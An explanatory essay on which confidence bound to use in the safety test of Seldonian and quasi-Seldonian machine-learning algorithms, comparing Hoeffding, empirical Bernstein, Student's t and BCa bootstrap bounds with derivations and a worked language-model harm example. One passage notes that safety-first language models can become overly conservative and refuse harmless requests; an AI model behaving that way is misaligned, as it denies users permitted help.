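# Choosing the confidence bound in a high-confidence safety test: Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, Student's t and the bootstrap

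## The safety test and the job of its confidence bound

A safety test is the last step of certain machine-learning algorithms. Such an algorithm trains a model, then measures how much undesirable behaviour the model produces on data not used for training. It returns the model only if those measurements show, with a confidence the user chose beforehand, that the behaviour stays within a limit. Otherwise, it returns no new model.

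The measurements come from a finite sample, which can by chance make a model look safer than it is. The test therefore compares the limit with an upper confidence bound instead of the sample average. This bound should lie at or above the true average with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Statisticians have several formulas for the bound, and these give different answers for the same 500 measurements, so a model can pass with one formula and fail with another.

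The design comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from records of past decisions. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) described an algorithm that limits the probability of returning a policy worse than a chosen baseline to a chosen level. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the idea to regression and classification in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called such algorithms Seldonian, after an Isaac Asimov character. In one example, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, while the Seldonian versions kept the gap between the two average errors within 0.05 with approximately 95 percent probability. In *Reinforcement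 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) used the same test at the end of language-model training to check that the expected harmfulness of the answers stays within a cap.

### How the test runs

Besides the data, the user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, a limit on it, and a probability δ (delta). The constraint value g is the true expected amount of the behaviour minus the limit, and a model is safe if its g is zero or less. Since g concerns an average, a safe model can still do harm in a single case. The user accepts at most a probability δ, often 0.05, of getting back an unsafe model.

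Nobody knows the true g of any model, so the algorithm has to work from data:

1. It splits the data into two parts, candidate data and safety data.
2. It trains on the candidate data and picks a single model, the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate on the safety data and gets one estimate of g per case. The estimates are independent of each other and unbiased, meaning that each one equals g on average.
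4. From these estimates it computes an upper confidence bound on g.
5. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise its output is "no solution found".

The last output is harmless when there is already something to fall back on, such as the current insulin dosing rule or the language model before the extra training. Thomas and his co-authors concede that the set-up may not suit problems that require a new decision.

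### What δ is a probability of

The formal requirement on the algorithm is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when it runs on D. By convention "no solution found" counts as safe.

People often misread this as a 95 percent chance that a particular model is safe. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues point out that this reading has no meaning: a given model either satisfies the constraint or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1. The only random thing in the formula is D. Imagine collecting 1,000 fresh data sets from the same source and running the complete algorithm on each. With δ = 0.05, the requirement is that no more than about 50 of those runs return an unsafe model. (The 2015 paper has a looser usage, in which calling a policy "safe" expresses a belief about it given the data. Here "safe" always refers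 to the true g.)

The limit applies to all runs, including those that return no model. Suppose candidate selection is so poor that every candidate is unsafe. Over 1,000 data sets, the test may still pass about 50 of them. All 50 returned models would be unsafe, yet the algorithm would have met its requirement. To work out how likely a returned model is to be unsafe, a user would also need to know how often candidate selection submits safe ones, which δ does not measure.

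### Why one candidate gets one test

Training on only part of the data seems wasteful. Why not search all the models using all the data, and return the best one whose upper bound is below zero?

Every model in the search is another chance for an unsafe one to pass the test by luck. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this in 2015 with two policies. If the algorithm tests both on the same data and returns either one that passes, the error rate can be as large as 2δ, because a mistake about either policy is enough. If 20 unsafe candidates each pass independently with probability δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The real figure could be lower, because the candidates share data and similar models tend to fail together. But a training run effectively compares a very large number of models and favors those that look good on the data it has.

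Splitting the data removes the problem, because the algorithm settles on a single candidate before it touches the safety data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, add that the standard bounds assume independent measurements, and that tuning a model to the safety data would break this assumption. According to UMass' tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses its candidate, as long as it doesn't use the safety data to do so. A second attempt on the same safety data after a failure brings the inflation back.

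Splitting the data means that each part can be used only for training or only for testing, and nobody seems to know the best ratio. The 2015 algorithm trains on one fifth and tests on four fifths. The code in UMass' *Safety Test* puts 40 percent into candidate selection, and the choice is described as arbitrary in its comments. In one of their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues trained on 72,000 samples and kept only 4,000 for the test. *SNPL* (2025) avoids the split by learning and certifying a policy on the entire data set, relying on the stability of the learning algorithm to control the error.

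### Two errors, one bound

The test can go wrong in two ways. It can return a candidate that violates the constraint, which is a false pass, or it can reject a safe candidate.

A false pass occurs when the candidate's true g is above zero but its upper bound is at or below zero. The bound is then below the true g, so it has failed. If the bound fails with probability at most δ, a false pass therefore also has probability at most δ, as Chittepu and colleagues explain. This step doesn't depend on the rest of the algorithm working well, so it holds even if the candidate comes from a bad optimiser or a badly chosen model class.

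The chance of passing an unsafe candidate is usually below δ, though. If the allowed average harm is 0.10 and the candidate's true average is 0.30, the bound would have to fall at least 0.20 below the true average for the candidate to pass. The unsafe candidates most likely to pass are those whose true average harm is just above the limit.

The test does not cap the probability of the other error, rejecting a safe candidate. Most of the bounds at issue amount to the sample mean plus a margin for sampling error, so a safe candidate passes only when its sample mean falls below the limit by at least the margin. A wider margin makes false passes rarer but rejections of safe candidates more common. At the extreme, an algorithm that always answers "no solution found" meets the δ requirement but is useless. More data shrinks the margin, so the practical comparison between bounds is mostly about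 data efficiency, meaning how few samples a test needs to pass a safe candidate.

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, whose *Seldonian Toolkit* is a software package for building such algorithms, plot the two errors together. They made up a data set of house prices and required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model that broke the requirement. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it, but returned no model until it had roughly 1,000 data points. The problem has a single input feature, so the figure of 1,000 is a poor guide to other problems, but Seldonian algorithms usually return nothing on small data sets and safe models on larger ones.

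The bound also influences which model the algorithm submits to the test. Candidate selection tries to predict whether a model will pass, using the same formula as the test but with statistics from the candidate data. A looser bound therefore pushes the algorithm toward more cautious candidates. Because the prediction would otherwise tend to be overconfident, the UMass tutorial doubles the margin at this stage, which it calls a hack.

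The safety test needs only an upper bound on g. If the bound is far above the true g, the worst result is a needless rejection, but if it is below, an unsafe model may go into use. A normal two-sided 95 percent interval guards against errors in both directions, usually allowing 2.5 percent for each, so its upper end is higher than the test requires. The safety test instead allots all of δ to the chance that the bound falls below the true g. The 2015 work constrains performance, so by the same logic its algorithm needs a lower bound. Constraints that apply in both directions, such as a limit on the gap between men's and women's grades, need two one-sided bounds, and the 2017 paper gives each of them half of δ.

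### Coverage

The argument about false passes assumes that the bound fails with probability at most δ. Whether this holds depends on the bound's coverage, the actual probability that it lies on the correct side of the true mean. Coverage can differ from the level the user requested. A bound labelled "95 percent" might have 99.9 percent coverage on one problem and 88 percent on another, depending on the sample size and the distribution of the individual measurements.

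A guaranteed bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every sample size and for every distribution in a stated class. That class is usually all distributions in which each measurement lies between a known minimum and maximum. The bound from Hoeffding's 1963 inequality is the standard example.

Student's t and the bootstrap give approximate bounds, whose coverage approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows but can fall short of it at any finite size. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports that Student's t lacks guaranteed coverage at small sample sizes even when the measurements are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

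Coverage above 1 − δ also has a drawback, because the margin is wider than necessary and the test rejects safe candidates more often.

Strictly, an algorithm is "Seldonian" only if its δ limit rests on no false assumptions, and one that uses an approximate bound is quasi-Seldonian ("semi-safe" in the 2015 paper). Chittepu and colleagues prove that their language-model algorithm meets the δ requirement, but the proof assumes that the harm estimates follow a normal distribution, and their test uses Student's t. In their 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues warn against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by adding an assumption that real problems satisfy only approximately. Philip Thomas is also an author of the language-model paper. By the stricter standard, the language-model algorithm is quasi-Seldonian, at least in the version with Student's t. Chittepu and colleagues note that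 Hoeffding's inequality could replace Student's t if the estimates are bounded.

### One candidate, 500 cases

For example, suppose each answer from a language model gets a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst possible). The user allows an average score of 0.10 and sets δ = 0.05. Candidate selection has submitted its one candidate, and the safety data contain 500 scored answers. Their sample mean is 0.06, and their sample standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores around the mean, is 0.10.

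The estimate of g is therefore 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the candidate looks safe. It passes the test if the bound adds a margin of at most 0.04.

The costs must be skewed. None can go below 0, so a standard deviation of 0.10 around a mean of 0.06 is possible only if at least one case has a cost above 0.22. Probably most answers have a cost near 0 and a few have a high one. The sample may contain too few or too many of the high-cost answers, and the user cannot tell which.

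Does this candidate pass?

One position is to use only guaranteed bounds, since a test whose error rate can exceed δ by an unknown amount does not meet the user's requirement. Another is to accept approximate bounds, on the grounds that guaranteed ones can require an impractical amount of data and that medical research already relies on Student's t and the bootstrap. The newest is to replace both with tighter guaranteed bounds, such as the Gaffke interval, which *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends. In *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved that the test underlying this interval is valid at every sample size.

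## The case for guaranteed bounds: Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein

The case for using only guaranteed bounds in a safety test starts from the fact that one person designs the learning algorithm and another later runs it on data the designer has never seen. In 2017, Thomas and colleagues argued that responsibility for good behaviour should move from the user to the designer, because the user may be an expert in medicine, say, but not in statistics. The user still chooses the constraint and δ, but the designer must ensure that the algorithm keeps to them.

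The designer of a safety test cannot know which distribution the data will come from. If the test works only for distributions with a certain property, somebody has to check each new data set for that property. The designer is no longer around to do it, and the user may not know how. A guaranteed bound removes the need to check because it works for every distribution on the known range.

### What the strict definition allows

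Thomas and colleagues define a Seldonian algorithm as "an algorithm that satisfies all of the behavioral constraints", meaning that it meets the δ requirement for every constraint the user sets, with no exception for awkward data. They write that inequalities such as Hoeffding's hold for any distribution "given minor verifiable assumptions", and a strict reading of the definition allows no other assumptions.

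*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) allows a safe reinforcement learning algorithm to assume only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, a very general model in which a program acts step by step and sees only part of the situation. An algorithm that also assumes, for instance, a normally distributed sample mean is only "semi-safe".

Hoeffding's bound needs independent measurements and a known range. The user can often confirm the range by reading the scoring code. If the code can only output harm scores from 0 to 1, all future scores will fall in that range too. Normality of the sample mean is much harder to confirm, because it depends on rare cases that the sample may not contain. If one answer in 1,000 gets a harm score of 1, a sample of 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing none of these, so the sample may not show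 how skewed the distribution is. Independence is also harder to verify than the range, but approximate bounds need it too.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful bound can also do without the range. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem. It applies to any set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members and whose means can be any number. If a method covers the true mean with 95 percent probability for every distribution in the set, its confidence interval also includes any other number, however far away, with at least 95 percent probability.

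If harm scores had no ceiling, one answer in a million could score a billion while the rest scored close to 0. The true mean would be about 1,000, but a sample of 500 answers would almost certainly contain only near-zero scores. An upper bound that is valid for this distribution would have to be at least about 1,000 for nearly every such sample. A known range rules out such distributions.

Thomas and colleagues also give an argument against their own quasi-Seldonian algorithms. They concede that a user may not know which false assumptions such an algorithm makes, and that a researcher could propose one whose assumptions make it irresponsible to use. They want researchers to state the assumptions clearly, but that helps only users who can judge whether the assumptions hold for their data, and they moved the burden to the designer because many users can't. Still, they departed from their own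 strict definition by using Student's t for both of their main applications, student grades and simulated diabetes treatment, and said that guaranteed methods tend to need too much data to be practical.

### Deriving Hoeffding's bound

The derivation is short, and it shows where the caution comes from.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the n measurements, each between a and b, with true mean μ and sample mean X̄. An upper bound fails when X̄ lands too far below μ. The task is therefore to find a margin t for which

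Pr(X̄ ≤ μ − t) ≤ δ

Let Yᵢ = μ − Xᵢ be the shortfall of measurement i from the true mean. Each shortfall has mean zero and lies in an interval of width w = b − a. Let S be the sum of all n shortfalls. Then X̄ is at least t below μ exactly when S is at least nt.

1. **Turn the probability into an average.** Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c. (No more than a tenth of people can earn ten times the average income.) Since S can be negative, the proof applies the inequality to e^(λS), where λ is any positive number: Pr(S ≥ nt) ≤ E[e^(λS)] / e^(λnt). Because the measurements are independent, E[e^(λS)] is the product of n separate factors E[e^(λYᵢ)].

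2. **Bound each factor.** Hoeffding's lemma states that E[e^(λY)] ≤ e^(λ²w²/8) for any Y with mean zero on an interval of width w. The curve e^(λy) bends upward, so between the two ends of the interval it lies below the straight line that joins its end points. Replacing the curve with the line can only raise the average, and gives the average for a variable that takes only the two extreme values. As a function of λ, the logarithm of this new average starts at 0 with slope 0. Its second derivative is the variance of a variable on the same interval, which can never exceed w²/4. A function with these properties stays at or below λ²w²/8.

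3. **Choose λ.** Together, the first two steps give Pr(S ≥ nt) ≤ exp(nλ²w²/8 − λnt). This holds for every positive λ, so the best choice is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, λ = 4t/w². The result is exp(−2nt²/w²).

4. **Solve for the margin.** Setting exp(−2nt²/w²) equal to δ gives t = w√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ X̄ + (b − a)·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

No step depends on the shape of the distribution. The margin contains only the range, the sample size n and δ, so given the range, a user can work out any one of the margin, n and δ from the other two, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Halving the margin takes four times as much data. A stricter δ widens the margin slowly, because δ enters through a logarithm. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the margin only about 50 percent wider.

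In the running example, the margin is √(2.996/1000), or about 0.055, and the bound is 0.06 + 0.055 = 0.115. That is above the limit of 0.10, so the candidate fails.

Hoeffding's bound does not use the sample standard deviation of 0.10. Any 500 scores between 0 and 1 get the same margin, whether they are nearly identical or half are 0 and half are 1. To pass, a candidate needs a sample mean of 0.045 or less, which is less than half the harm the user was willing to allow.

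### Why Hoeffding's margin is usually too wide

Much of the excess comes from the second step of the derivation, which replaces the real data with data that lie only at the two ends of the range. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, note that Hoeffding's interval is in effect an interval for data with variance 1/4, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. Scores have that variance, a standard deviation of 0.5, only if half of them are 0 and half are 1.

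In the example, a candidate near the limit cannot have data like that. If the average harm is 0.10, the standard deviation is at most 0.30, reached when a tenth of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The observed standard deviation s is 0.10, so the standard error of the sample mean (the typical size of its sampling error, s/√n) is about 0.0045, and Hoeffding's margin is 12 times as large.

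The mismatch is worst for rare events. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes testing a system's grasp of a subject by sampling its answers. One test must show that the probability of a ridiculous answer is below 0.00052. A Chernoff bound, which adapts to how rare the event is, needs fewer than 10,000 answers. Hoeffding's formula needs more than five million, even if none of them are ridiculous. Many safety constraints have this form, because the behaviour is already uncommon and the user wants assurance that it is very uncommon.

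Some of the excess comes from the first step, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential (often called the Cramér–Chernoff method), which overstates the probability of a large error even when the variance is known. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, measured the effect on simulated yes/no data with a 25 percent chance of "yes". They set δ to 0.05 and averaged the failure rate over 300 trials and every sample size from 1 to 3,000. Hoeffding's bound failed about 0.2 percent of the time and Bernstein's, which uses the true variance, about 0.6 percent, both far below the allowed 5 percent.

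These data have a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5, so Hoeffding's worst-case assumption about variance explains only a small part of the result. Even if the standard deviation were 0.5, Hoeffding's margin would be about 2.4 standard errors. By the normal approximation, the mean of a large sample falls that far below the true mean less than 1 percent of the time.

### Using the variance: the empirical Bernstein bound

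An inequality published by Bennett in 1962 replaces the worst possible variance with the true one. If σ is the true standard deviation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ X̄ + √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + (b − a)·ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The square-root part equals Hoeffding's whole margin when σ is half the range, and it shrinks in proportion to σ. With a known σ of 0.10, the margin in the running example would be only 0.013.

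But the user doesn't know σ, and Jain and colleagues warn that substituting the sample variance would not always give a valid interval. For example, suppose one answer in 200 is harmful and scores 1, and the rest score 0, so the true mean is 0.005. About 8 percent of samples of 500 contain no harmful answer. In those samples both the mean and the standard deviation are 0, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.002, which is below the true mean. A test meant to have a 5 percent error rate would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, because samples that miss the harmful answers also underestimate the variance.

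Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this by putting an upper confidence bound on the standard deviation as well. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

σ ≤ s + (b − a)·√( 2 ln(1/δ′) / (n − 1) )

where s is the sample standard deviation. They then put this into Bennett's inequality.

Now the result can go wrong in two ways. The sample standard deviation may be so low that the bound on σ fails, or the sample mean may be so low that Bennett's inequality fails. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities (statisticians call this the union bound). So each gets half of δ, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) everywhere. After some rounding up, the result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

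μ ≤ X̄ + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7(b − a)·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The square root is the variance term. It grows with the spread of the observed scores and shrinks like 1/√n. The rest is the range term, which doesn't depend on the observed spread and shrinks faster, like 1/n. Its factor of 7/3 is 1/3 + 2. The 1/3 comes from Bennett's inequality, which assumes the variance is known. The 2, which accounts for six sevenths of the range term, is needed because the variance is unknown and the sample standard deviation may be too small.

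Splitting δ also widens the variance term, by about 11 percent at δ = 0.05. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that a later version of the bound avoids the split.

Maurer and Pontil wanted a way to choose between models during training that accounts for how reliably each model's error can be estimated. Their theorem also applies to a safety test. It is slightly more general than the test needs, because the measurements must be independent but don't have to come from the same distribution.

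For the running example, ln(2/δ) is 3.689. The variance term is √(2 × 0.01 × 3.689/500), or about 0.012, and the range term is 7 × 3.689/(3 × 499), or about 0.017. The margin is 0.029 and the bound is 0.089, so the candidate passes.

Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein give opposite verdicts on the same 500 answers, and neither verdict breaks the promise to the user. Even empirical Bernstein is cautious, with a margin of between six and seven standard errors. To allow for error in s, it in effect treats the true standard deviation as 0.22 when the observed one is 0.10.

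### When each bound is tighter

Hoeffding's bound is tighter than empirical Bernstein on small samples and on data spread about as widely as possible, because it has no separate range term and doesn't split δ. The table gives margins for scores between 0 and 1 with δ = 0.05.

| Sample size | Hoeffding margin | Empirical Bernstein margin if s = 0 | Empirical Bernstein is tighter when s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
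| 50 | 0.173 | 0.176 | (never) |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.41 |

At 50 measurements, the range term alone is larger than Hoeffding's whole margin, so empirical Bernstein is looser even if every score in the sample is identical. It can first be tighter at 52. As the sample grows, the standard deviation below which empirical Bernstein is tighter rises towards 0.45. Shekhar and Ramdas give a limit of 0.458 for two-sided 95 percent intervals. Since the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, Hoeffding's bound is tighter on large samples only when most scores are close to 0 or 1, with a substantial share at each end.

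The choice of bound also depends on the safety test's limit. With a limit of 0.10, a candidate can pass only if its sample mean is below 0.10, and scores with a mean that low have a standard deviation of at most about 0.30. That is below the crossover at n = 500, so at that sample size empirical Bernstein passes every candidate that Hoeffding passes, plus some others, whatever the distribution of scores. At n = 50 no candidate can pass with either bound, because both margins are larger than 0.10. Hoeffding's advantage on small samples is useful only when the limit is large compared with the range of the scores.

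If a test computes both bounds and uses the smaller one, a failure of either bound can cause a false pass, so the probability of a false pass can be as high as 2δ. The same can happen when an algorithm tests two candidates on the same data. One fix is to choose the formula beforehand, using the standard deviation in the candidate data. Another is to give each bound δ/2. In the running example, that raises the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.089 to about 0.094, and the candidate still passes.

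The formula in the table can also be misleading when the range is very wide. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* describes Maurer and Pontil's bound as the better one when the sample is large and the range is large relative to the variance. Both conditions matter because the range term grows in proportion to the range. Importance-weighted data, which reweights records from an old policy to estimate the results of a new one, can have a range so large that the bound is useless without truncation.

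### Does the caution cost only data?

One defence of guaranteed bounds is that their caution only means the test needs more data. A wide margin can't cause a false pass, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

Experiments support the claim about false passes. Thomas and colleagues generated artificial job applicants and asked for a linear model whose average prediction errors for two groups differed by at most 0.1. In 2,000 trials, the version with Hoeffding's bound never returned a model that broke this limit, but it needed hundreds of times as much data as the Student's t version before it usually returned a model.

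The claim that nothing else is lost is weaker. While the test lacks data, the old system stays in use. The convention that "no solution found" counts as safe is only about what the algorithm returns, and the system it leaves in place may be bad. Suppose that the current language model in the running example has an average harm score of 0.15. Hoeffding's bound would reject a replacement that scored 0.06 on 500 answers, and users would go on getting the more harmful answers until somebody collected more data. For a diabetes patient whose current insulin rule often causes low blood sugar, the wait could be dangerous. (If the constraint only requires the new policy to be no worse than the old one, the algorithm has kept its promise either way, but the patient is no better off.)

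The models that pass may also be less useful, because a wide margin pushes candidate selection toward more cautious models. Chittepu and colleagues observe that language models that put safety first can become overly conservative and refuse to respond. A team with 500 test cases and Hoeffding's bound has to aim for a sample mean of 0.045, and may end up with a model that refuses too many harmless requests. Both problems go away with enough data, but some teams have to decide with the data they have.

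Users may also give up on the test. Thomas and colleagues expect that those who keep getting "no solution found" will be tempted to ignore the constraint and run ordinary regression instead. They argue that a shortage of data doesn't justify going back to methods with no guarantees. I expect some users to do it anyway, and the guarantee won't apply once they stop running the test.

The case for accepting these drawbacks is that the user can see them. After "No solution found", the user can collect more data or reconsider the limit before a fresh test, whereas a false pass looks exactly like a correct one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the tradeoff similarly, saying that high-probability bounds are more conservative but protect against worst-case outcomes. With an approximate bound, the user doesn't know how often false passes happen, because that depends on the distribution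 nobody was able to check. How much a guaranteed bound's protection is worth depends on how far an approximate bound's error rate rises above δ.

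## The case for approximate bounds: Student's t and the bootstrap

The case for approximate bounds is that a safety test's guarantee benefits nobody if the test rejects nearly every candidate a team can submit and the team keeps getting "no solution found".

In a 2017 experiment on student grades, Thomas and colleagues required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points. Their test pairs each woman with a man and takes the difference between the two errors. Grades run from 0 to 4, so if the predictions do too, this difference can lie anywhere from −8 to 8, a range of 16. The dataset covered 43,303 students, and the safety data held at most about 17,300 pairs. With δ/2 for each direction, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.165, more than three times the allowed gap, so Hoeffding's bound would reject even a model whose sample gap was exactly zero. The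 version with Student's t returned a model in every run.

(This counts against Hoeffding's bound more than against guaranteed bounds in general. The range term of empirical Bernstein would be only about 0.01 here, so it might well have passed a fair model.)

Some users also can't wait for more data. In the diabetes simulations, each day gives one measurement, so six months gives about 180 per patient. With 180 measurements, Hoeffding's margin is 9 percent of the range, and importance weighting makes the range much wider. The approximate version found better insulin policies with three to six months of data. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common.

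Thomas and colleagues describe approximate bounds as a middle ground. They also considered a more permissive rule, under which an algorithm could return any model that the data don't show to be unsafe, so that a third party could never use those data to prove negligence. In the running example, this rule would accept a model with a sample mean of 0.105 and the same spread, because 500 answers are too few to show that its true mean is above 0.10. With very little data it would accept almost any model, and they set the idea aside because it gives no satisfying guarantee.

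### From "semi-safe" to "quasi-Seldonian"

Thomas and colleagues first named this compromise in 2015. They called an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it makes "a false but ...", such as that the sample mean is normally distributed.

The argument for tolerating approximate bounds is that even a safe algorithm has to assume that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. This includes assuming stationarity, meaning that the world behaves the same way when the policy is in use as it did when the data were collected. In practice it often doesn't. Companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because conditions drift. When the stationarity assumption is badly wrong, a guaranteed bound removes the error from the approximation but leaves the larger error from non-stationarity. The approximation error still matters, since the two errors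 can add up, and in a stable environment normality may be the worse assumption.

In 2017 the idea got its present name, "quasi-Seldonian", and a wider scope, because the user could now define the constraint. The requirement on the algorithm changes by one symbol, from Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ to

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≳ 1 − δ

The new symbol means "greater than or approximately equal to", with no numerical limit on the approximation. When δ is 0.05, an algorithm that returns unsafe models 6 percent of the time presumably qualifies, but readers must judge for themselves whether one with a rate of 12 percent does. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate bounds "are not real confidence bounds".

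In exchange for this freedom, designers have to state their assumptions. For example, the first line of the pseudocode for the 2017 regression algorithm, above the inputs, includes the assumption that the sample gap between the two groups is normally distributed. The line also specifies a non-standard estimate of the variance, although the t-test function printed in the same paper uses the standard one. The difference is negligible with thousands of students, but it shows that a stated assumption can differ from the code.

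The remaining argument is that researchers routinely use these methods in high-risk medical work. The 2015 and 2017 papers both make it, citing the same two studies of coronary heart disease risk. This is decent evidence that careful people find the methods good enough, but weaker evidence about safety tests. Readers of a medical study weigh its interval along with everything else they know about the disease. But a safety test accepts or rejects a candidate based directly on the bound, and that candidate comes from an optimiser that searched for models likely to pass.

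### Student's t

William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published the method in 1908 under the pen name Student. With probability approximately 1 − δ,

μ ≤ X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1)·s/√n

The margin is the standard error times t(1 − δ, n − 1), the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below with probability 1 − δ.

The formula comes from the ratio

T = (X̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

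which measures how many standard errors the sample mean lies from the true mean. Gosset's discovery was that if the data are normal, T has the same distribution whatever the true mean and the true standard deviation are. Statisticians can therefore tabulate it once and for all. T falls below −t(1 − δ, n − 1) with probability δ, and rearranging the opposite event gives the bound.

If the true standard deviation were known, the multiplier at δ = 0.05 would be 1.645 for every sample size. To allow for error in s, Student's t raises it to 1.83 for 10 measurements but only 1.65 for 500.

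In the running example, the Student's t margin is 1.65 × 0.10/√500, or about 0.007, compared with 0.029 for empirical Bernstein and 0.055 for Hoeffding. The bound is 0.067, which is under the limit of 0.10, so the candidate passes. With the same spread of scores, a candidate could pass with a sample mean as high as 0.092 using Student's t, but only 0.045 using Hoeffding. A team using Student's t can therefore train a less cautious model.

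The formula doesn't include the range. Bahadur and Savage proved that a bound like this can't be valid for every distribution, so it has to rely on some assumption about the data.

The UMass tutorial states that assumption as the sample mean being normally distributed. It is often misstated as "the data are normal", but individual harm scores can be very lopsided, provided that the average of 500 of them varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve.

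We can expect this because of the central limit theorem. As n grows, the distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal curve whatever the distribution of the individual scores, as long as their variance is finite. The sample mean lands far from the true mean only if many independent scores deviate in the same direction, and deviations in opposite directions mostly cancel.

Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a normal distribution, shows how fast this happens. The skewness of a mean of n independent scores is the skewness of one score divided by √n. Suppose 26 percent of answers score 0.23 and the rest score 0, which gives about the same mean and standard deviation as the running example. A single score takes only two values and has a skewness of 1.1, but the mean of 500 such scores has a skewness of about 0.05, and its distribution is hard to tell from normal. If instead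 one answer in 1,000 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a single score would have a skewness of about 32, and the mean of 500 would still have a skewness of 1.4, which is far from normal.

So "large n" has no fixed meaning. The assumption that the sample mean is normally distributed is also never exactly true for harm scores. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of independent variables can be exactly normal only if each variable is normal, and a score between 0 and 1 can't be, because a normal variable has no minimum or maximum. Users therefore have to judge how wrong the assumption is at their sample size.

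### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the sample mean from the data rather than assuming it is normal. Ideally, the user would collect thousands of fresh samples of 500 answers and see how much their means vary. The bootstrap treats the one available sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it.

Each new sample, called a resample, consists of 500 draws with replacement from the 500 observed scores, so some scores turn up two or three times and about 37 percent don't turn up at all. The scatter of the 2,000 resample means around the original mean of 0.06 approximates the scatter of real sample means around the true mean.

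The percentile bound is the simplest to read off. It is the mean at the 95 percent position, about the 1,901st, when the 2,000 means are sorted from lowest to highest.

This method has a weakness when harm scores are skewed to the right. An unlucky sample contains too few of the high scores, so its mean is too low, and all of its resamples have the same shortage. Bradley Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), from 1987, keeps the same resamples but takes the bound from a different percentile of their means. Thomas and colleagues, who needed a lower bound on performance, took their 2015 version from a guide for medical statisticians. The steps for an upper bound on harm are as follows, with numbers that assume the 500 scores have a skewness of 4.

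1. Draw 2,000 resamples, compute the mean of each, and sort the means.

2. Compute the bias correction, z₀. Count the resampled means that are below the original sample mean, and find the point on the standard normal curve with that fraction of the area to its left. If exactly half are below, z₀ is 0. With skewed scores slightly more than half are, say 1,024 of the 2,000, and z₀ is 0.03.

3. Compute the acceleration, a. Leave out the first score and take the mean of the other 499, then put it back and leave out the second, and so on. This gives 500 leave-one-out means yᵢ, whose average is ȳ. Then a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6·[Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)). For a sample mean this works out as the skewness of the scores divided by 6√n, which is 0.03 here.

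4. Adjust the position. Let z be the normal value for the requested confidence, 1.645 for 95 percent. The new value is z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)), or about 1.79. The normal curve has 96.4 percent of its area to the left of 1.79.

5. Take the resampled mean at the 96.4 percent position, which is about the 1,928th instead of the 1,901st. If the position falls between two means, interpolate.

If z₀ and a are both 0, step 4 returns 1.645 and the result is the ordinary percentile bound.

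The acceleration, a, adjusts the bound for how the spread of the sample mean changes with the true mean. The resampled means vary about as much as sample means would if the true distribution looked like the sample. But if high-harm answers are more common than they were among these 500, the true mean is higher than the sample suggests, the scores are more spread out, and sample means vary more than the resampled means do. An upper bound has to allow for this case, so a positive a raises it.

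For these numbers, the BCa bound is about 0.068 and the Student's t bound is 0.067. The candidate passes easily with either one. The BCa margin is about 13 percent wider, which could change the result only for a candidate close to the limit.

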